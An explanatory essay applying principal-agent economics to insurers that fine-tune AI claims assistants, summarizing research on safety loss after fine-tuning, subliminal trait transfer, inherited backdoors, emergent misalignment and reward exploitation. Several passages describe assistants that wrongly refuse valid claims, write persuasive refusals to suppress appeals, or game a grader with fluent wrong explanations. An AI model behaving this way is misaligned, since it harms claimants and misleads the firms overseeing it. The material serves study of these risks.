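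Tuning may also wear off under further training. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), by Ji and colleagues, treats a model as a way of compressing text. For a data set $D$, the compression rate is

$$\gamma=\frac{H(D)}{H_\theta(D)},$$

where $H(D)$ is the smallest number of bits per token that any predictor could need and $H_\theta(D)$ is the number that this model needs. If the minimum is 1.0 and the model needs 1.25, the rate is 0.8. Ji and colleagues find that when somebody trains the model on something new, its rates for the older data sets change in inverse proportion to their size. The model holds on to the enormous pretraining text and forgets the much smaller set that taught it to be an assistant. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

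*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarizes a further prediction of this theory, that the more thoroughly a model has learned its later behavior, the faster it reverts. If so, more training would improve that behavior at first but would not make it last longer.

A firm's own data is tiny compared with the pretraining data. Five hundred transcripts of 2,000 tokens each come to a million tokens, while developers pretrain on trillions. Suppose Travelers tuned a model on claims calls in the spring and then tuned the result on billing calls in the fall. By Ji and colleagues' account, the claims training would fade first, along with some of the developer's post-training, including safe behavior. Travelers would do better to go back to the base model and train on both sets together. A model that nobody trains further does not drift. Ji and colleagues caution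 that they rely on an untested assumption about how the data is distributed, and that they did not check the effect over the whole of training.

Thomson's case shows that tuning can change a model deeply. An inexpensive first step made the model more politically neutral, and the effect lasted through the long training that followed, though the later stages may have helped sustain it. The legal training also changed the model's work outside law. Itzhak and colleagues cite work in which longer tuning altered a model's internal mechanisms, depending on the task and how well the base model could already do it.

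How deeply fine-tuning changes a model seems to depend on how much training a firm does and how precisely it targets a behavior. Training on a thousand examples of good answers mostly affects which of its existing habits the model uses. A firm that measures a specific tendency and trains against it can change that tendency a great deal.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from another model with the same base by training on its output, even when that output never mentions the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told one model (the teacher) that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a second model (the student) on these numbers, and afterward the student sometimes named cats as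 its favorite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and also in a small Qwen model. Another group found it in a small model from Google's Gemma family.

Cloud and colleagues saw the trait pass only when teacher and student had the same base or closely matched ones. A short calculation suggests why. Let both start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's weights have moved by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input $x$, the outputs of the two models then differ by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ records how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step to imitate the teacher on $x$, under a squared-error loss, its weights move by $\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. To see whether this is toward the teacher, multiply it by $\Delta$:

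$$\Delta\cdot\eta J_x^{\top}J_x\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, even if $x$ is a list of numbers. If the student had started from different weights, the gap between the two models' outputs would mostly reflect their different starting points, and a step that narrowed it might have nothing to do with cats.

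A firm could meet this problem if it used a model to write its training data, which costs less than hiring experts. If State Farm tuned GPT-4.1 on practice calls written by another version of GPT-4.1, the tuned model might pick up tendencies that no reviewer could find in the transcripts. Text from a model with a different base should be safer, because hidden traits of this kind should not pass between unrelated bases. If Alibaba trained on Claude's answers, as Anthropic has complained, its models should not have picked up Claude's hidden traits, though they could have picked up visible habits such as its phrasing.

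The effect's practical importance is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adapters. If that's right, a firm that trained all of a model's weights would avoid it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so its customers can't tell whether they are exposed.

### What becomes the firm's own

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that when people write code with AI, the choices they leave to the model converge on the same defaults, while the ones they make themselves stay diverse. Fine-tuning seems to work similarly. Behavior that a firm's examples or grader cover often enough can become specific to that firm, and the rest comes from the shared base model.

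Some parts of a base model are hard for a firm to change. *Inherited Weights* (2026) lists five things that a tuned model inherits from its base. It inherits most of its knowledge, because tuning mainly teaches format, and adding new facts this way makes a model more likely to invent others. It inherits its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, because replacing it would mean relearning the model's whole input layer. It also inherits the base's associations and opinions, its licence, and anything hidden in it, such as memorized text or a planted backdoor.

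The table combines this list with the experiments. Its last column assumes a firm that trains as heavily as Thomson Reuters did.

| Property | After fine-tuning on a developer's platform | After heavy training from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, format, order of questions | The firm's own | The firm's own |
| Judgment of what makes a good answer | The firm's own where its examples or grader cover it | The same, with more freedom in choosing the grader |
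| Knowledge | Mostly shared | Partly the firm's own |
| Biases and blind spots | Mostly shared | Shared unless the firm finds them and trains against them |
| Tokenizer | Shared | Shared in practice |
| Memorized text and backdoors | Shared | Possibly shared, and hard to check |
| Terms of use | The developer's | The base model's licence |

A firm's own tuning therefore has the most influence on behavior it can easily see and score, such as whether the assistant follows the claims script. The entries on biases and blind spots are the least certain, since they rest mostly on small open models, and no study here compared two rival firms' tuned versions of a large commercial model.

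Switching to another developer's base model would replace every shared item in the table, but it might not remove the errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, even if different companies made them. A model with a different base would be a better independent check on an insurer's assistant than a second version of that assistant, but a person would still need to review the claims on which both models agreed.

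## Attributes that no firm's performance measure contains

A car insurer's assistant may refuse a claim that the policy covers, and the driver may believe it and give up. If nobody at the insurer rechecks refused claims, the mistake won't appear in any figure the company looks at. Even if the insurer fine-tunes the model further, or pays for one that no other customer influences, its figures will still omit these drivers.

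Coverage is the share of what people care about that the performance measure includes, and it is separate from incentive power. Most forms of customization give a firm more incentive power, but coverage improves only if the firm can measure more and wants to.

### How a reward for one task drains another

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure. Both sides can be right, because a reward for one task also affects how an agent divides its attention among all its tasks.

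Take a human claims handler who spends effort $t_1$ on closing files and $t_2$ on making sure that refusals are correct. The insurer can count closed files, but it can't tell which refusals were correct, so it pays a bonus at rate $\beta$ on $t_1$ only. Let the handler's cost be

$$\tfrac12 t_1^2+\tfrac12 t_2^2+g\,t_1t_2-t_1-t_2,$$

where $g$ again measures how much one kind of work interferes with the other. The last two terms mean that the handler likes doing some of each task and would do it without a bonus, just as teachers teach some creative thinking whatever the tests contain. The handler sets $t_1+gt_2=1+\beta$ and $t_2+gt_1=1$. With $g=0.5$, a higher bonus raises $t_1$ and lowers $t_2$.

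If a unit of the two efforts is worth $B_1$ and $B_2$ to the insurer, Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus becomes

$$\beta=\frac{B_1-gB_2}{1+rs(1-g^2)}.$$

Each extra unit of effort the bonus draws to closing files takes $g$ units away from checking refusals, so the insurer must subtract the value of those $g$ units. The table uses $g=0.5$, $B_1=1$ and a risk-neutral handler ($r=0$). The joint gain is the value of the work minus the handler's cost.

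| Bonus rate | Effort on closing files | Effort on correct refusals | Joint gain if $B_2=1$ | Joint gain if $B_2=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

An insurer that cares only about closed files sets the bonus at 1, and its handler stops checking refusals. If correct refusals matter as much as closed files, the best bonus is 0.5. If correct refusals matter twice as much, the best bonus is zero, even though the insurer can count closed files perfectly. In the earlier formulas, the losses from sharing an agent mostly disappeared when the agent was indifferent to risk, but this loss remains.

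Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that both tasks are equally tiring per hour, that the builder will put in some hours for a flat fee, and that the job is worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. The best contract then has no bonus for punctuality, because even a small bonus would lead the builder to spend every hour on finishing on time. They suggest that this is why such bonuses are rare in home renovation and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

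A language model does not enjoy its work, but the developer's post-training gives the shared base some care in explaining a refusal before any insurer tunes it. This care is the counterpart to the handler's unpaid effort. Tuning that rewards only completed filings could reduce the care if completing filings and explaining refusals compete, or increase it if they support each other. At $g=-0.5$, the best bonus in the formula rises above $B_1$. Thomson's legal training improved general work with tools and worsened coding, so both effects can occur in one model.

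A principal that can't measure a task can forbid the activities that compete with it instead of using a weak reward. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of an office that bans personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit, and they expect more such rules where performance is hard to measure. An insurer could build its claims software so that the assistant can approve a claim or pass it to a person but can't refuse one.

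The principal can also split the work. In Holmström and Milgrom's model of two identical workers, the best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and the other the rest. This should be cheaper with models than with people, since a firm can copy a model. A heavily tuned copy could collect the facts of the accident, while an untuned copy decides which claims need a person. But some tasks can't be split, because the same assistant has to be both quick and patient with the same caller.

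### What a partial objective drives down

The claims handler had only two tasks. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens to everything an objective leaves out when an AI system pursues it for a long time. In their model, the state of the world has $L$ attributes and the principal wants more of each, but the system's objective contains only some of them. A constraint limits how much of the attributes the world can hold at once, so past some point more of one means less of another.

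If the system settles down, every attribute missing from the objective provably ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little to raise an attribute in the objective.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is harder still. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the system's objective, and they track the sum of the two (the measured total below). The table shows one path the system could take, with illustrative starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

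| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Measured total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 18.0 |
| Early | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Later | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 | 12.0 | 19.1 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The designers see steady progress throughout. The true total also rises at first, because the site began with too little revenue, but then falls below where it started.

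Here the loss is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Some neglected attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute matters less than the one before.

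A short tuning run is unlikely to reach this limit. The theorem assumes that the system optimizes its objective completely, but a firm that tunes on several hundred transcripts stops early, so its model stays close to the base model. A model that is still improving may also get better at several things at once. For an insurer, the early row of the table may therefore be a better guide than the last one, but the insurer can't tell from the measured total when the early stage ends.

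Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies, which are to make the system leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged and to update the objective regularly so that it always contains the attributes that currently matter most. Updating alone guarantees improvement only if the system moves slowly between updates and doesn't waste resources, and the principal can switch it off.

Combining the two works better. In each round, the designers choose the attribute where a little more would add the most value and the one where a little less would reduce value the least, and the system holds the others fixed. In the example, the designers would first trade well-being for revenue until both reached 5.8, which raises the true total from 18 to 19.7. They would then trade revenue for engagement, and finally well-being for diversity, until all four attributes were at 5 and the total was 20, the highest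 possible.

An insurer that steers its agent with a system prompt can update the agent's objective daily, while one that relies on fine-tuning has to retrain it. Either way, somebody has to notice which attribute is getting worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a system leave unchanged a large and unknown set of attributes. Their remedies are also designed to protect value for a single principal, so they don't protect an attribute that only other people care about.

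### Wrongly refused claims at two insurers

The assistants described earlier take reports, but suppose Travelers and State Farm each had one that recommended whether to pay a claim, and each sometimes recommended against paying a valid one. Whether a separate model for each company would help the drivers who were wrongly refused depends on who can count those drivers and who wants to.

Suppose first that Travelers counts wrong refusals and State Farm doesn't. Travelers has senior adjusters recheck a random 100 of every 1,000 refusals. If they find 8 mistakes, Travelers estimates that about 80 of the 1,000 were wrong. It then rewards speed and correct refusals at a rate of 1 each, while State Farm rewards only speed. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that both models respond to rewards as the claims handler did, with the base model's pull replacing the handler's unpaid effort.

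A single set of weights trained on the average of the two companies' rewards would put 0.67 units of effort into correct refusals for both. If each company trained its own copy, Travelers would get 1.33 units and State Farm would get none, so the average would stay at 0.67. Exclusive models would help Travelers and its claimants, but State Farm's claimants would lose the benefit they had been getting from Travelers' reward.

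The result is different if neither insurer can recheck refusals, perhaps because the evidence is gone by the time anyone looks. Both want to avoid wrong refusals, but they can count only appeals. If 80 of an insurer's 1,000 refused drivers had valid claims and 20 of those 80 appealed, the insurer sees only 20 cases. A model that learns to reduce appeals from 20 to 10 may be refusing fewer valid claims, or it may be writing more convincing refusals. An exclusive model has the same problem, because the insurer would train it on the same count. By Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning, the insurer does better with a weak reward for fewer appeals and a rule that sends doubtful claims to a person.

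With its own model, a company could at least keep the reward weak while a rival strengthened the reward for its model. Holmström and Milgrom interpret some evidence on human agents in a similar way. Studies of the electronics industry found that firms tended to employ their own salespeople where they had trouble measuring what each one sold. A firm can give an employee a flat wage and expect some attention to customers' goodwill, whereas an independent seller on commission has less reason to provide it. This would also explain Regan and Tennyson's finding that exclusive insurance agents received less profit-based pay than independent ones.

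In other cases the cost falls entirely on people outside the contract. A driver whose car was hit by an insurer's customer may claim on that customer's policy. This driver did not choose the insurer and can't punish it by leaving. Suppose the valid claim is for $2,700, one in ten such drivers contests a refusal, and each contested case costs the insurer the $2,700 plus $1,000 in expenses. A wrong refusal costs the insurer $370 on average, which is $2,330 less than paying the claim, before any penalty from a court or regulator. An insurer that trained its model to keep payments low would reward these wrong refusals.

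Stronger incentives make this worse. In the claims handler's model, raising the rate on the measured task from 0.50 to 0.67 reduces effort on correct refusals from 0.33 to 0.22. In the lobbyist example, two principals offered the 0.50 rate and a single principal offered 0.67. The difference counted as a loss from sharing there, but the lower rate is better for the outsider in the claims handler's model.

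### What tuning does to behavior nobody trained

In these models, neglected attributes suffer because they compete with rewarded ones. Experiments on language models show that a neglected behavior can also deteriorate when nothing in the training data rewards the deterioration.

Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model requests that it should refuse and had GPT-4 score the answers. The table shows the share of answers that received the worst score.

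| Model | Tuning data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

One pass through the Alpaca data raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 5.5 percent to 31.8 percent. When Qi and colleagues mixed in examples of proper refusals, the rate fell only to about 20 percent, and increasing the number of these examples from 250 to 1,000 made no further difference.

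Both models are long out of date, but the problem persists in newer ones. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that tuning on school mathematics made two newer small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, substantially less safe, though tuning on harmful data reduced their safety more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss to damage in a mechanism near the model's output that directs harmful requests to a refusal. If so, the model still has much of what it needs to refuse, which would explain why its safety is easy both to lose and to recover.

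*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes repairing a tuned model by copying the base model's refusal direction into the tuned model's weights. A firm that tunes an open-weight model could try this. A customer on a developer's platform can't edit the weights, so it has to rely on the developer's safety tests or run its own.

An insurer's training data would probably contain few harmful requests, so training on it might make the assistant more willing to help a caller invent an injury. The insurer would not notice this change until somebody asked for such help, whereas it would quickly notice if the assistant asked questions in the wrong order.

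Betley and colleagues reported a stranger side effect in 2025, which they named emergent misalignment. They tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it didn't mention to the user. On questions unrelated to code, the tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). None of this was in the training data. Comparison models tuned on secure code did not behave this way.

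Later work suggests that the effect is real but less general than it first looked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original eight test questions were chosen after the fact, and that a planned set of 48 gave a misalignment rate of 6 percent instead of 20. Using 240 new prompts, they reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested twelve open models. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed it consistently. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another replication, by Dickson, in which open models gave misaligned answers well below 1 percent of the time.

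The subject of the training data matters a good deal. When Schreiber and Goldstein tuned models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all twelve did worse on the alignment test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Advice that harms the person asking is closer to an insurer's business than faulty code is. A company that tuned on old transcripts without removing the wrong refusals would teach its model to fail callers, though mostly sound transcripts should do far less damage than data that is bad throughout.

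How a tuned model misbehaves may also depend on the base model it shares with others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment after narrow tuning is broad but uneven across questions. They could use the original model's internal activity, recorded before tuning, to predict which questions a tuned model would answer badly. Two insurers that tuned the same base model on similarly flawed data might therefore see their assistants misbehave on the same topics.

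### Repairs that pass the test

Misalignment from fine-tuning can sometimes be avoided with little loss of task performance. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with insecure code, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven cases where the effect appeared, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the task performance. With GPT-4o they had no access to intermediate versions, so they trained it at 3 percent of the default learning rate, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment with almost no loss of task performance. But with the medical data, stopping early never prevented misalignment without a larger loss of task performance, because the task itself was to give bad advice.

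Other repairs look better than they are. Several groups reported that a little good data quickly undoes the damage. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found the same with Qwen2.5-14B, which returned to normal after 40 examples of sound financial advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They conclude that both the damage and the repair depend heavily on superficial features of the data, which is a reason to doubt dramatic results in either direction.

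Dubiński and colleagues tested three common repairs: mixing in harmless data, training on harmless data afterward, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behavior looked acceptable. All three worked on the standard questions and lowered the overall rate of misbehavior, but with each, some misbehavior came back when a question resembled the original training data.

An insurer should test its tuned assistant on conversations like its claims calls. If it used only general questions, it could find no problem and still have one on claims calls, because those resemble the training data.

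Broad misalignment can also arise when a firm trains with a grader instead of examples. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists studies in which it arose when models learned to exploit their reward, including in a developer's production training, and one in which the rewards had no harmful content. The grader for the deer claim gave half marks to a fluent but wrong explanation. If a model learned to write such explanations on purpose to collect those marks, the harm might spread beyond its explanations.

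Nobody in these studies rewarded the models for worse refusals or for praising Nazis. An exclusive model would not have prevented either result, because the training that caused them was already for a single principal.

### Whether a shared agent protects outsiders

If an exclusive agent serves one principal's measure too faithfully, outsiders might be safer with an agent that several principals share. One argument for this comes from Costa, Ferreira and Moreira (2005), as summarized in *Common Agency, Organizational Design and the Hold-Up Problem* (Carrasco, 2010). They gave each principal in a model like Dixit's a bias toward some of the agent's activities, and found that if the biases are large, two principals can do better than one because the biases offset each other.

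For example, in the claims handler's model, suppose one insurer rewards only speed and another only correct refusals, each at a rate of 1, and both tasks matter equally. If each insurer has its own agent, each agent puts 2 units of effort into the rewarded task and none into the other, for a joint gain of 2.0. A shared agent that responds to the average of the two rewards puts 1 unit into each task, for a joint gain of 2.5 per insurer.

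This works only if the biases point in different directions. If both insurers reward speed alone, the shared agent ignores refusals just as two separate agents would. Insurers are probably biased the same way here, since all of them save money when a valid claim goes unpaid. A developer's other customers might include lawyers who represent refused drivers and want the opposite. But the lawyers' prompts and tuning affect only their own conversations, so they could offset the insurers' bias only through the training of the shared base model.

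Outsiders also can't count on several principals to weaken each other's incentives. In Carrasco's own model, a firm carries out two public projects and knows more about its costs than its regulators do. When each project has a separate regulator, the regulators compete for the firm's attention and give it stronger incentives to cut costs than a single regulator would. Carrasco welcomes this because the firm also invests more in its abilities. But if the cost cuts harmed something neither regulator measured, stronger incentives would do more harm than weaker ones.

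A better argument for sharing is that the developer's rules set a minimum standard. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets a customer firm turn its models against the people they talk to, and an insurer can't override that rule with a prompt. Holmström and Milgrom recommend this kind of prohibition where performance is hard to measure, and it doesn't depend on the insurer caring about the people it protects. A firm that trains from open weights can remove that standard, because it can change the base model's values as Thomson Reuters did.

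The developer that sets this floor is not neutral, however. It is an agent whose principals are mostly users, customers and governments, and refused claimants are not among them. Training on users' ratings can make a model sycophantic, and Anthropic gave up most of its limits on military use under pressure from the Department of Defense. A driver who was hit by someone else's car and never speaks to the assistant has little influence on any of these groups.

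If the developer's shared floor has a gap, every firm that relies on it has the gap too. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of overlooking some way in which an assistant can mislead a refused driver, and an insurer that writes its own rules has a 40 percent chance. Among 20 insurers, an average of 2 would have the gap under the developer's rules, compared with 8 if each wrote its own, so on average drivers are much better off with the shared floor. But there is a 10 percent chance that all 20 have the gap at once, while 20 independent insurers would practically never all miss it. In that case no insurer's record looks worse than another's, so the gap is harder to discover. Once someone finds it, the developer can repair every model that still runs on its platform with one correction.

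Under either argument, the refused drivers still lack a principal who measures what happens to them. A state insurance regulator could recheck a random sample of refusals and fine the insurer for each wrong one. In the claims handler's model, fines equivalent to a rate of 1 on correct refusals would raise effort on those refusals from 0 to 1.33 if the insurer reflected the fines in its AI model's training. This would be true whether Travelers and State Farm shared an AI model or each had its own.
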